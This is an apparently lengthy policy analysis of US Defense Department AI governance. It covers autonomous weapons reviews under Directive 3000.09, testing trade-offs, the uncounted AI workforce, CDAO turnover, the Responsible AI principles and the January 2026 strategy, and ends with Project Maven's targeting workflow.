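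Some weapons also need a senior review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. DOT&E advises these officials through a working group but does not approve weapons itself. The Deputy Secretary may waive the review for "urgent military need", but Congress now requires the department to report each waiver.

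The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to control each shot. The US government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level can vary by weapon or situation. The judgment may consist of deciding when, where and why to use the weapon, with proper care and in line with the law of war. A commander could meet this standard by sending an autonomous vessel into an area for a fixed time and letting it select targets there.

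Even some officers have misunderstood the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that it required a human to authorize the engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called him "simply wrong".

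Nobody outside the department can tell how strict the senior review is in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. That could mean no proposed weapon met the criteria, or the department had waived the review for those that did. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that, after the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had entered the process.

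### The revision due in September 2026

In the June 2026 memorandum, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year to keep up with changes in AI. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published a revision, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version. By law, the Secretary must tell the defense committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some members of Congress may learn of a revision before the public does.

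The memorandum gave reasons to expect either a stricter or a looser revision. It called for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it also told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It defined reliability as performing without failure under given conditions, which a series of trials can measure. Its definition of robustness included continuing to work outside the intended operating conditions. Trials are much weaker evidence of that because testers have to guess which conditions to try.

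Agencies were also ordered to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing national security AI and to include an AI test range in a plan for computing resources, if Congress provides the money. Standard methods could fill some of the gaps in the directive, for example by setting how many trials a weapon needs for a given level of risk.

In a letter to Hegseth, Arizona Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the dangers to US troops (Gallego, 2026). According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. A host country might then restrict American bases or overflights, so an adversary would have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Testers would have to look for weaknesses that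 an enemy could exploit, which takes longer than checking normal performance.

Others want the revision to settle what the directive covers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The directive's tests would then apply to systems that are not covered now because a separate drone or missile carries out the strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the existing definitions over replacing them. A broad definition would catch more risky software but could also overwhelm the few officials who do the reviews. DOT&E, one of the offices that advise on the reviews, now has about half the civilian posts it had in early 2025.

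### Does testing slow weapons down?

Pentagon officials often blame weapon program delays on problems found in testing. GAO agrees that many delays appear during testing but attributes them to earlier decisions. Programs win approval with optimistic assumptions about how well a weapon will perform, testers show that it performs worse, and managers then need more money and time. GAO called testing the "canary in the coal mine". Skipping a test would leave the fault in the weapon for troops to discover.

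The Navy's drone programs partly support this explanation. The MQ-25 and Orca programs reported manufacturing and supply problems that less testing would not have fixed, and testing did not stop the Navy from deploying Triton with unresolved faults.

GAO's report also criticized the test process as slow and linear, with testers often reacting to a nearly finished design. DOT&E similarly argued in 2024 for moving tests earlier, because problems found late take more money and time to fix. The Pentagon's current approach to testing may well add months that a better sequence would save. Neither office measured how much of a typical delay comes from running tests and how much from fixing the problems they reveal, so nobody can say how much time a cut in oversight would save.

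The average time for major programs to deliver a first capability rose from 10 years in GAO's 2019 review to about 12 in its 2025 review, even though the department rewrote its policies between the two reviews to emphasize speed. The reviews covered somewhat different sets of programs, and both came too early to show whether cutting DOT&E's staff shortened delivery times.

The complaint about slow testing has more force for AI, because a targeting model may need hundreds of new trials after each update, while a ship's hull needs one long series. If an enemy changes tactics every few weeks, requiring 300 trials without a failure for each version could leave troops using software that the enemy has already learned to fool. Delay can also lead to more civilian deaths if the new system would have been more accurate than the people it assists. The US government argued in 2018 that automated target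 identification could let weapons strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Testers could check this claim by giving human operators the same trials and comparing error rates, which would also show how low the software's failure rate needs to be.

The military can reduce the number of trials without lowering the standard by limiting the conditions in which it uses the weapon. If commanders may use a drone only over open sea in daylight, 300 trials without a failure in those conditions are good evidence for that use, and testing in other conditions can wait. Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to stay within limits of time and area. Testers can also match the number of trials to the harm a failure would do. Thirty trials may be enough for a reconnaissance drone whose worst error is a wasted flight, while software that could mistake a bus for a missile launcher needs thousands.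 Limiting use works only if commanders keep to the tested conditions, which becomes harder in a war if the only drone available on land has been tested only at sea.

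## The AI workforce

The Pentagon needs people with technical skills to write requirements for AI, test it and check it after each update. In December 2023 GAO reported that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills, though it had made that workforce a priority in its 2018 AI strategy. In 2021 a national commission that Congress had set up to study AI and security called the department's shortage of AI talent one of the greatest obstacles to being "AI-ready" by 2025.

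The House Armed Services Committee requested the audit, which took almost two years. GAO's auditors read strategies and personnel rules and interviewed officials from the five military services, several Pentagon offices and six organizations that do AI work, including the National Security Agency. They examined how the department defines and plans for its AI workforce but did not assess the workers' skills.

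### Why job titles are a poor guide

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, defines occupational series for civilian jobs, such as computer science and data science. Each military service has its own occupation codes for its members. A 2020 law required OPM to create a series for AI or update an existing one by mid-2022. OPM officials decided that AI work was spread across too many occupations for a separate series and planned to issue guidance on classifying AI jobs instead.

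The Joint AI Center surveyed civilians who said they did AI work. Of the 93 who replied, more than a quarter were operations researchers, and others were computer scientists, information technology specialists and meteorologists. The survey was too small to describe the whole department, but it shows why counting AI workers by job title would be inaccurate. For example, counting only computer scientists would include those who maintain payroll software and leave out a meteorologist who trains forecasting models.

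Some organizations had their own workarounds. Managers at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency could search personnel records for AI skills, and the Air Force had six special codes for enlisted members with AI experience or training. These results can't be added together because each organization counts something different.

### From work roles to a forecast

The department's solution was to use work roles, which describe the tasks a person does regardless of job title. In September 2022 it added five AI roles to its catalog of cyber jobs.

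| Code | Work role | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 623 | AI/machine learning specialist | Designs, builds and modifies AI tools |
| 672 | AI test and evaluation specialist | Tests AI and reports results and concerns to leaders |
| 733 | AI risk and ethics specialist | Assesses technical and social risks from design to use |
| 753 | AI adoption specialist | Helps people use AI tools |
| 902 | AI innovation leader | Sets an organization's plans and policy for AI |

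Adding a role to the catalog does not identify the people who do the work. To find out whether it had enough AI testers, for example, the Army would have to get its commands to enter code 672 in the personnel systems for every position that involves AI testing. The department would also have to set qualifications for the role. Otherwise, one command might require a doctorate in statistics and another only a two-day course.

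The Army could calculate its shortage only then. In a made-up example, if it found 60 such positions and 25 qualified people in them, it would be 35 people short. If a fifth of the 25 left within a year, it would need 40 more people to fill every position. If new drone programs also added 20 positions, it would need 60.

GAO found that the department had defined the roles but had not entered the codes, even though the personnel systems could already accept them. It also had not set the qualifications or updated its workforce guidance. Officials thought updating the guidance could take until January 2025.

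The CDAO had the authority to assign the work to other offices and set deadlines, but had only briefed them on what they might have to do. Its officials wanted to wait for the personnel agency's guidance. GAO thought the department could start anyway, because the guidance was due long before the department could finish its own steps. The guidance was then late too.

Until the department finishes, it cannot answer four basic questions, which FEDweek summarized from GAO's report:

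- Whom should a definition of the AI workforce include or exclude?
- Which positions require AI skills?
- What is the current state of the AI workforce?
- What AI workforce will the department need in the future?

Experience with cyber jobs suggests this could take many years. Work on a common federal list of cyber roles began in 2007, and the first version came out in 2012. In December 2022, GAO was still recommending that the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force add US Cyber Command's work roles to their personnel systems.

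### The dispute over roles and job series

GAO recommended that the CDAO assign responsibility for the remaining steps and set a timeline for them. It also asked the department to make its civilian personnel plan consistent with its broader strategy. The department partially concurred with all three recommendations. It argued that GAO had confused the process for defining work roles with the one for occupational series, and had put the steps in the wrong order.

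A job's series does differ from its work role. A series is how the government classifies a job, and two computer scientists in the same series may have different work roles. However, GAO replied that it had followed federal and Pentagon guidance and that the department had never explained where the confusion was. GAO did remove the example steps from its draft recommendations, including a model of AI skills that the department had since decided not to build. The department's proposed wording still called for setting qualifications and entering codes, so the two sides agreed on most of the work.

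In August 2024 the department sent GAO a plan to code the AI roles by September 2026, which it said would need more money. It planned to assign responsibility for the coding by the end of March 2027, six months after the coding was due, partly by naming AI officers and workforce managers in each component.

Both recommendations were still open in May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of GAO's October report. The September 2026 date has passed, and GAO has not confirmed that the department met it.

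The department has made more progress on the personnel plan. The version for fiscal 2024 and 2025 includes pilot projects for hiring AI specialists, intended to measure whether more qualified people apply and whether hiring gets faster. GAO rates that recommendation as partially addressed because the department's plans still use several overlapping terms for the people who do AI work, such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent".

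### What Congress has required and asked

Congress addressed the AI workforce in the NDAA for fiscal 2022, two years before GAO's report. Section 226 required the department to review where it could use AI, set performance goals and assess gaps in AI skills among civilian and military personnel. It also called for measures of recruiting, training and talent management. Section 909 required the department to identify, recruit and manage digital talent, which the law defines to include AI, data science, autonomy and software development.

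The department can't reliably calculate its AI skills gap, the difference between the people it needs and the people it has, until it has coded its positions. Its answers to Congress under section 226 are therefore likely to rest on surveys and estimates.

In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed questions that members might put to the department:

- How will it recruit, train and keep people with AI skills when private companies want them too?
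- What balance does it intend among uniformed personnel, civilians and contractors who develop and maintain AI?
- What resources does it need to test, validate, monitor and oversee AI throughout its life?
- How does it measure AI's effect on productivity and on the number of people it needs?

The analysts noted that the Pentagon's rules on reliability and human oversight may increase its need for people who test and monitor AI. They thought contractors could add capacity in the short term, but that relying on them too heavily might weaken the department's institutional knowledge and continuity, and might give contractors work that only government employees should do.

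Pentagon officials told GAO that, to recruit AI workers, they could already skip some steps of competitive hiring, offer higher pay and repay student loans. The Air Force offered up to $30,000 toward loans in return for three years' service, and the Army could commission experts directly as officers. GAO did not assess how well these tools worked, and without a count of its AI workforce the department would struggle to show that they had reduced a shortage.

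### Departures from the AI office

The CDAO, which leads the effort to define the AI workforce, has lost many of its own staff. Its first chief, Craig Martell, resigned in early 2024. Radha Plumb held the post from April 2024 until January 2025. Douglas Matty took over in April 2025 and left in December for the Golden Dome missile defense program.

By the spring of 2025 the office had also lost senior officials in charge of analytics, acquisition, command and control, and military experiments, along with the director of the Defense Digital Service and the director's team. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* quotes one official as saying that the organization was "clearly in crisis". The CDAO did not disclose how many employees had accepted offers to leave. A defense official said many of the changes were meant to better match staff to the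 office's functions.

The office then abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* expected minimal effect on the mission because the other directorates had their own technical staff.

The best available figures come from Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025), which reported that the CDAO had lost nearly 60 percent of its workers, including two top architects of the Advana data platform. One defense official put the cut in contractor staff at 80 percent. Upgrades to Advana slipped, and in July 2025 the department paused a planned $15 billion contract to expand its data and AI work. The department called claims of dysfunction unfounded. Most of the article's sources were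 anonymous, and the department has not published a headcount that would confirm or refute the figures. However, officials separately told the DoD inspector general that staff turnover and shortages had contributed to the weak controls on Advana's data.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who now oversees the CDAO, gave a different reason for the departures in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025). He said good people had left because the office was not turning its work into usable capability. He also called rebuilding "really hard right now" because private companies pay AI experts so well. Both explanations may be right, since Martell left before the 2025 cuts began.

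Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy chief, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that moving the office under Michael let it work much more quickly. But *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its 10 authorized Responsible AI positions by February 2026, and that officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring.

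### A tenth of the civilian workforce

The CDAO's losses were part of a larger reduction in the Pentagon's civilian workforce, which shrank by about 78,000 people, or about 10 percent, in 2025, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). By December, 46,229 people had left under deferred resignation programs, which put most of them on paid leave until they resigned or retired. The department also dismissed about 1,600 probationary employees.

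The hiring freeze reduced the department's civilian workforce more than the resignation offers did. The department hired about 33,800 civilians in 2025, roughly 59,500 fewer than usual. If it had hired at its normal pace and lost the same number of people, that workforce would have shrunk by only about 18,500.

Nobody knows how many of those who left worked on AI, because the department had not finished assigning codes to AI roles. The missing codes may also have made it harder to protect AI jobs from the freeze. The Defense Health Agency, for example, could list about 110 job series, such as physicians, in which its hospitals could keep hiring, but no single series covered AI specialists. The resignation offers may also have appealed most to people with good prospects in private industry, though no published data show whether AI staff left at a higher rate than others.

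The law requires the Defense Department to analyze the effects on workload, readiness and five other factors before it reduces planned civilian staffing. Of the 14 components GAO reviewed that had made such reductions before 2025, only one could document its analysis of all seven factors. Officials said the 2025 cuts brought some benefits, including better organization, but also strained capacity. GAO recommended a plan to collect and share lessons from the cuts. The department agreed but gave no indication that it would do so, according to Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026).

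### Whether vendors and AI tools can fill the gap

Pentagon leaders could reasonably reply that they need fewer in-house specialists than they did in 2023. The department now buys ready-made models from companies that can pay AI experts more than the government can. AI tools also save staff time. Michael said they had greatly shortened the time it takes to write mandatory reports to Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Those reports grew in number from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020.

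This reply is most convincing for building AI, the work of role 623, because a vendor can design and update a model without the Army employing anyone who could do the same. It is weaker for testing and risk assessment, because a vendor has a financial interest in the result. The department can hire a separate company to run the tests, as the Army does through Project Linchpin, but its own staff still have to decide what failure rate to accept, keep the vendor from seeing the test data and judge whether the results are believable. Contracts also get interrupted, as DOT&E found when a work stoppage disrupted its access to test data.

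Advana depends on expertise that the department cannot easily buy. Adding a single data source to help train AI can take months of security review, and the work needs people who know where the department keeps its data and what the data mean. "Literally, there's no one else to do it," one defense official told Defense One.

AI tools could do part of the testing, for example by writing test cases or comparing the answers of two versions of a model. But a tool trained on data similar to the model's might miss the same errors. Someone would have to try the tool on cases with known answers before relying on it. AI can also draft a report to Congress on the AI workforce in minutes, but it can't provide a count of those workers because no personnel system contains one.

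The five roles may go out of date. The department wrote them before chatbots were widely used, and in late 2023 CDAO officials told GAO that the field was changing rapidly. In December 2025 the department gave most of its employees access to commercial AI tools, so a definition that included everyone who uses AI would soon cover nearly the whole department.

A narrower count would be more useful to an overseer. The department could start by counting the testers (role 672) and risk specialists (role 733) in the offices that buy, test and approve weapons. That would show whether enough people are available to check what vendors deliver, without first settling who else belongs to the AI workforce. It would also cost less than coding all five roles, which the department has said it needs more money to do.

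## Policy and ethical rules for military AI

The people who have to apply the Pentagon's ethical rules for AI include testers and risk specialists, whom the department has not yet counted. In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued six Responsible AI tenets for putting them into practice, and in June 2022 she signed a plan that divided the work into 64 tasks, which the department calls lines of effort.

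### Five principles, six tenets and 64 tasks

The principles cover all of the department's AI, from office software to weapons. The last column of this table gives hypothetical examples for software that recognizes tanks.

| Principle | What the department committed to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and care, and stay answerable for the AI | A commander answers for a strike on a wrongly identified vehicle |
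| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Testers check whether the software mistakes one region's farm trucks for tanks more often than another's |
| Traceable | Staff understand how the AI was built and how it works, from methods, data and documents they can audit | The program office can find out which images the vendor used for training |
| Reliable | The AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life | Testers who approved it for the desert test it again before a unit takes it into snow |
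| Governable | People can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off | The crew can disengage the software if it starts marking buses |

The tenets are mostly about the organization around the AI. DSIAC, a Pentagon-funded information center, names them in DSIAC's *U.S. Department of Defense Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. In brief, they ask for:

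- governance, with clear oversight and accountability in each component and across the department
- warfighter trust, through training and through testing that includes real-time monitoring
- common tools and risk management over the whole life of an AI product
- requirements validation, which means writing Responsible AI into the requirements for a system
- an "ecosystem" of allies, universities and companies that cooperate on shared norms
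- a workforce with the skills to do all this

Hicks's 2022 plan presented the rules as a way to speed the adoption of AI, because troops and managers hesitate to use AI they do not trust. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first tasks the components finished was to name or hire a Responsible AI lead.

Most of these rules are not binding. The CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, which helps a project team check its work against the principles, is voluntary. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's latest review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction, although officials understood that they should carry it out. Weapons are a partial exception, because the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the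 ethical principles. A team building a tool outside the directive, such as software that only recommends targets, could skip a tenet without breaking a binding rule.

### What the early strategies left out

GAO rated nine AI strategies and plans, including those of the military services, in its first broad review of the department's AI policy, published in March 2022. The auditors checked each one for seven elements they expect in any comprehensive strategy and for three more, covering ethics, workforce and risk, from federal internal control standards.

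| Element | Fully covered | Partly covered | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and objectives | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mission statement | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Workforce | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Roles and coordination | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethical values | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Problem, scope and method | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Activities, milestones and performance measures | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Resources and investments | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Risk | 0 | 4 | 5 |
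| Outside factors that could affect success | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The strategies covered their aims well but their costs and risks poorly. They scored fairly high on ethical values, but a plan that promises ethical AI without describing the risks gives a program manager little to act on. The ratings record whether a document covered a subject, so a high score does not show that a service did what it wrote. For example, GAO gave 8 of the 9 plans full marks for workforce nearly two years before it found that the department could not identify its AI workers.

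For the same review, GAO surveyed 61 people in 39 organizations about how they worked together on AI, and 54 replied. The organizations already collaborated in many formal and informal ways, but officials were still drafting guidance to define who was responsible for what.

The department agreed to include every element in future strategies, and GAO closed that recommendation after the CDAO issued a new strategy in November 2023. GAO explained that the new strategy included the four parts of GAO's accountability framework, which overlap with the ten elements. GAO's explanation does not mention costs or risk, so the closure is weak evidence that the new strategy filled the two most important gaps.

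### The office that waited for its charter

For almost three years, the CDAO lacked a chartering directive, the document that would establish which policies it was responsible for, along with its other duties, its powers and its relations with other offices. On February 1, 2022, the day the CDAO started work, the Deputy Secretary told the department's director of administration to prepare one by June 1, according to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum on the Initial Operating Capability*.

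The directive was still a draft in June 2024, when DoD OIG finished an evaluation it published that November. Officials blamed the amount of coordination across the department and a shortage of staff to publish policies for the delay. An instruction to carry out the charter was also a draft, as was the implementation plan for the 2023 strategy, though the CDAO completed the plan before the evaluation was published.

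The Deputy Secretary had made the CDAO responsible for "digital infrastructure" that supports AI, while the department's chief information officer was already responsible for information systems. The evaluators found that officials from the two offices disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" covered and worried that their duties overlapped. A charter could have settled this by defining the term.

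The evaluators also counted more than 60 directives, memos and other authoritative documents still assigned to the four organizations that had merged into the CDAO. An official looking for the current rule on an AI project could therefore find one assigned to an office that no longer existed, such as the Joint AI Center. The draft charter and instruction would have canceled or absorbed only six of these documents.

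The inspector general concluded that the department "may not be effectively implementing" AI, but the evaluation does not identify a project that failed because of the missing charter. The inspector general had also planned to examine how the CDAO buys and develops AI, but limited the work to policy after seeing the delays.

John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy chief for policy, accepted that the department might not be getting the full benefit of AI but denied that the lack of a plan was the reason. He suggested blaming the department's "organizationally siloed structure" instead. The evaluators declined to add that explanation because they had no evidence for it, though the argument over infrastructure seems a fair example of what he meant.

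The Department of Defense's charter, *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), sets out the officer's responsibilities, relationships and authorities. It took effect on November 18, 2024, nearly two and a half years late and four days after the date on the inspector general's report. Maher (2024) noted in *CDAO releases charter on AI policy and strategy* that the accompanying instruction was still to come.

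In August 2025, the department moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering and ordered an update to the directive that serves as the office's charter. GAO asked in 2022 for guidance defining the components' roles in working together, but that guidance is not due until April 2027.

By late November 2026 the office had also been renamed the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts wanted the Pentagon to tell the public more about the office, as the CDAO used to do.

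### Ten AI projects, one at each component

In its October 2026 review, GAO examined what the components had done to apply the principles and tenets. Between June 12 and August 14, 2025, it surveyed 10 components: the five military services, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI use case, such as software for recognizing targets, processing surveillance or supporting tactical decisions.

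| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | 9 of 10 components had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 of 10 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| The use case's requirements | 4 of 10 respondents said none matched the Responsible AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it; 3 did not know |
| Risks in operational use | 6 offices had identified some; 4 had not |

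EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that all 10 components had taken at least one step toward the governance tenet. Nine had an oversight body or plans for one, but at least two of those nine had not taken steps to define its activities.

The answers about requirements have more direct consequences, because if the requirements do not mention monitoring or the ability to shut a system down, nobody has to test for either. The four answers do not prove that the systems were unsafe or that their builders ignored the principles. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were in early stages, when requirements may still change.

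The three respondents who did not know about monitoring may work in offices that have not decided who will watch for drift. Such an office has probably not asked the vendor for the necessary logs or set aside money for people to read them.

Six offices said they had identified risks in using their AI, which is not necessarily a bad sign, because the department wants offices to look for risks. The four that had found none may have had low-risk projects, been at an early stage or not looked hard enough.

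GAO cautioned that the 10 cases do not represent the whole department. Even in a random sample, three uncertain answers out of 10 would be consistent with a true share of about 7 to 65 percent, or roughly 25 to 250 of the 378 use cases the department had reported. The survey also predates the January 2026 strategy, although GAO updated its descriptions of the cases through March 2026.

Some components described obstacles that better guidance would not remove. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the most sensitive military AI presumably runs. The Air Force reported that the data, algorithms and other characteristics of companies' proprietary models were not transparent. This makes the traceable principle hard to follow, because staff cannot audit data without access to it.

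### How the coordinating council lapsed

Components are supposed to resolve such problems in the Responsible AI Working Council, the department's permanent working-level group on the subject since May 2021. CDAO officials told GAO that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so most of GAO's survey took place during the lapse. They said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on managing AI risk. CDAO was also changing chiefs and losing staff during those months.

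The council had no charter of its own, and no document set out its members' duties or how often they had to meet, so nobody broke a rule by letting it stop. Officials at four components told GAO they had run into problems in that period that working together could have eased. Bot Mutiny gives two of GAO's examples.

Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work from the 2022 plan. Its 64 tasks belong to different offices, and some are of little use unless those offices agree. For example, one office might draft standard wording for AI requirements that calls for "adequate monitoring," while the office that decides how to test them has no way to measure it. The council was the obvious place for the two offices to work this out.

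The Air Force had difficulty getting practices from other components while it was building its own governance structure. It could wait for them or design its own. Designing its own would keep work moving but could create conflicts later. For instance, the Air Force and the Army might buy the same commercial model but require different evidence before allowing its use. The vendor would then have to satisfy both services, and neither could easily rely on the other's approval.

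These examples rest on what officials told the auditors, and they describe delay and duplicated effort, not an accident. They still show why undefined roles matter, because the Joint Staff and the Air Force both wanted to follow the rules but could not get the help they needed.

The council has resumed meeting but still had no charter when GAO published its review, and GAO warned that the council could lapse again. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts, including an AI ethicist, for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which runs the program, but the division had filled only three. Czyz called the staff "a very small number of folks" for the whole department.

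As of April 2026, nearly four years after Hicks signed the plan, CDAO records listed 29 of the 64 tasks as incomplete. The count does not show whether the department had finished the hard tasks.

GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider stepping in on GAO's older AI recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with both new recommendations in an email. GAO told NPR that the Pentagon had not carried out either by October 22, and the Pentagon did not answer NPR's question about when it would.

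### The January 2026 redefinition

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued the strategy that calls for an "AI-first" force. One passage of the Department of War (2026) memo has the title "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" and promises to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". It contains these orders:

- The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers.
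- It must use models free of vendors' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.
- The CDAO had 90 days to set benchmarks for a model's objectivity, as a main criterion for buying it.
- The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.
- The CDAO must bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. Hegseth set no deadline for this.

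In the older rules, the department set limits and duties for itself. The new passage orders the CDAO to revise existing guidance, but otherwise covers what companies may build into the models they sell. It does not address who monitors a system after deployment or how much testing the system needs, and it neither repeats nor repeals the five principles.

The principles therefore remain in place, but their meaning is less certain, most clearly for the equitable principle. Hegseth wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the department, and a cautious official might read that as a reason to drop work on bias. But a target recognizer that makes more errors with one country's vehicles than another's is biased in a way that has nothing to do with ideology, and finding that bias would serve the objectivity Hegseth wants. The CDAO could clarify whether such work should continue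 when it revises the guidance.

CDAO officials told GAO that the office's Policy Branch plans to write new AI policies or adjust old ones. The branch uses "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare real AI use cases with existing policy to find gaps and safety problems. This could produce shorter, more practical rules because officials start from a system someone wants to use.

The June 2026 White House memorandum restored some of the older language. It requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is close to the governable principle. The memorandum also holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties at every level of command.

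The same memorandum revoked a 2024 presidential memorandum and its guidance, which had listed prohibited uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for high-impact ones. President Trump gave officials 90 days to write a replacement policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. He also told agencies to review their AI guidance every year.

### The case for fewer rules

Hegseth's main argument is that military AI is a race. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and in a January speech at SpaceX he complained about decisions that take committees months or years. The White House memorandum blames earlier administrations' bureaucracy for slow adoption and dangerous dependence on single vendors, and says competitors field AI with little regard for human oversight. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’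 for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the CDAO, as saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

The audits support part of the case for fewer rules. The department needed nearly two and a half years beyond its deadline to agree on one office's charter, and the charter was out of date nine months later. Its 2022 plan has 64 tasks and a staff of three to support them. A department that changes its rules this slowly will struggle with AI models that companies replace every few months. Supporters of fewer rules can also point out that the law of war and a commander's responsibility for an attack apply even if no one has completed a Responsible AI checklist.

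A commander can take responsibility for a system only if they have some idea of how it behaves, which depends on the testing and monitoring that the tenets call for. The council's lapse also weakens the claim that less process means more speed, because the Air Force had a harder time setting up its own system after the meetings stopped. The 2022 plan was based on the assumption that rules speed adoption by building trust, while Hegseth assumes that they slow it. The department could test these assumptions by comparing how long similar AI projects took with and without the Responsible AI steps.

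The strategy's deadline makes such a comparison more pressing, because Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. At 20 trials a day, testers of a narrow task could complete 600 in that time. If none failed, that would be enough to put the failure rate below about half a percent. For a chatbot with many uses, testers might not have agreed by then on what counts as a failure.

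Hegseth also ordered Michael to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. He listed testing and certification policies among the "blockers" to remove. The ethical principles, the tenets and Directive 3000.09 are not statutes, so on its face the board's authority covers all of them. The law requires waivers of the directive's senior review to be reported, but the strategy does not require the board's waivers to be reported. Members of Congress would have to ask the department or request an audit to learn of them.

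## Project Maven and AI used in combat

The DoD inspector general has evaluated Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, at least three times since 2019. Two of the three reports are classified in full, and the third covers contracts, so the public has no official figure for how often Maven's software misidentifies something, although US forces used it in 2026 to help strike thousands of targets in Iran.

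### From drone video to a strike order

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the House in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching the feeds for small anomalies. Satellites added to the backlog. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a satellite company executive's 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

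Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, which specializes in combining data from different systems, became the main industry partner.

Palantir is also the lead software company for the Maven Smart System, one product of the wider program. Analysts and commanders use it to go from an image to an attack in a single program. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the process runs roughly like this:

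1. Drones, satellites, radars and other sources send in data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer vision models, which recognize objects or people in pictures, scan the images and put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst accepts or rejects the software's label.
4. The software lists the aircraft or other weapons that could attack the target and compares them by time, distance and fuel.
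5. A person picks one and orders the strike.
6. The user watches the result through the sensors.

People make the decisions in steps 3 and 5, but they mostly see what the software shows them. Because a person orders each strike, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons may not cover the system. The demonstrations do not show how long each check takes in wartime or what legal review accompanies it. A fixed target, such as a naval base, may come from older intelligence records instead of a camera, so the quality of those records would matter more than the accuracy of the computer vision.

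Palantir's software later used a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, to let people question the system in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. These figures don't measure accuracy.

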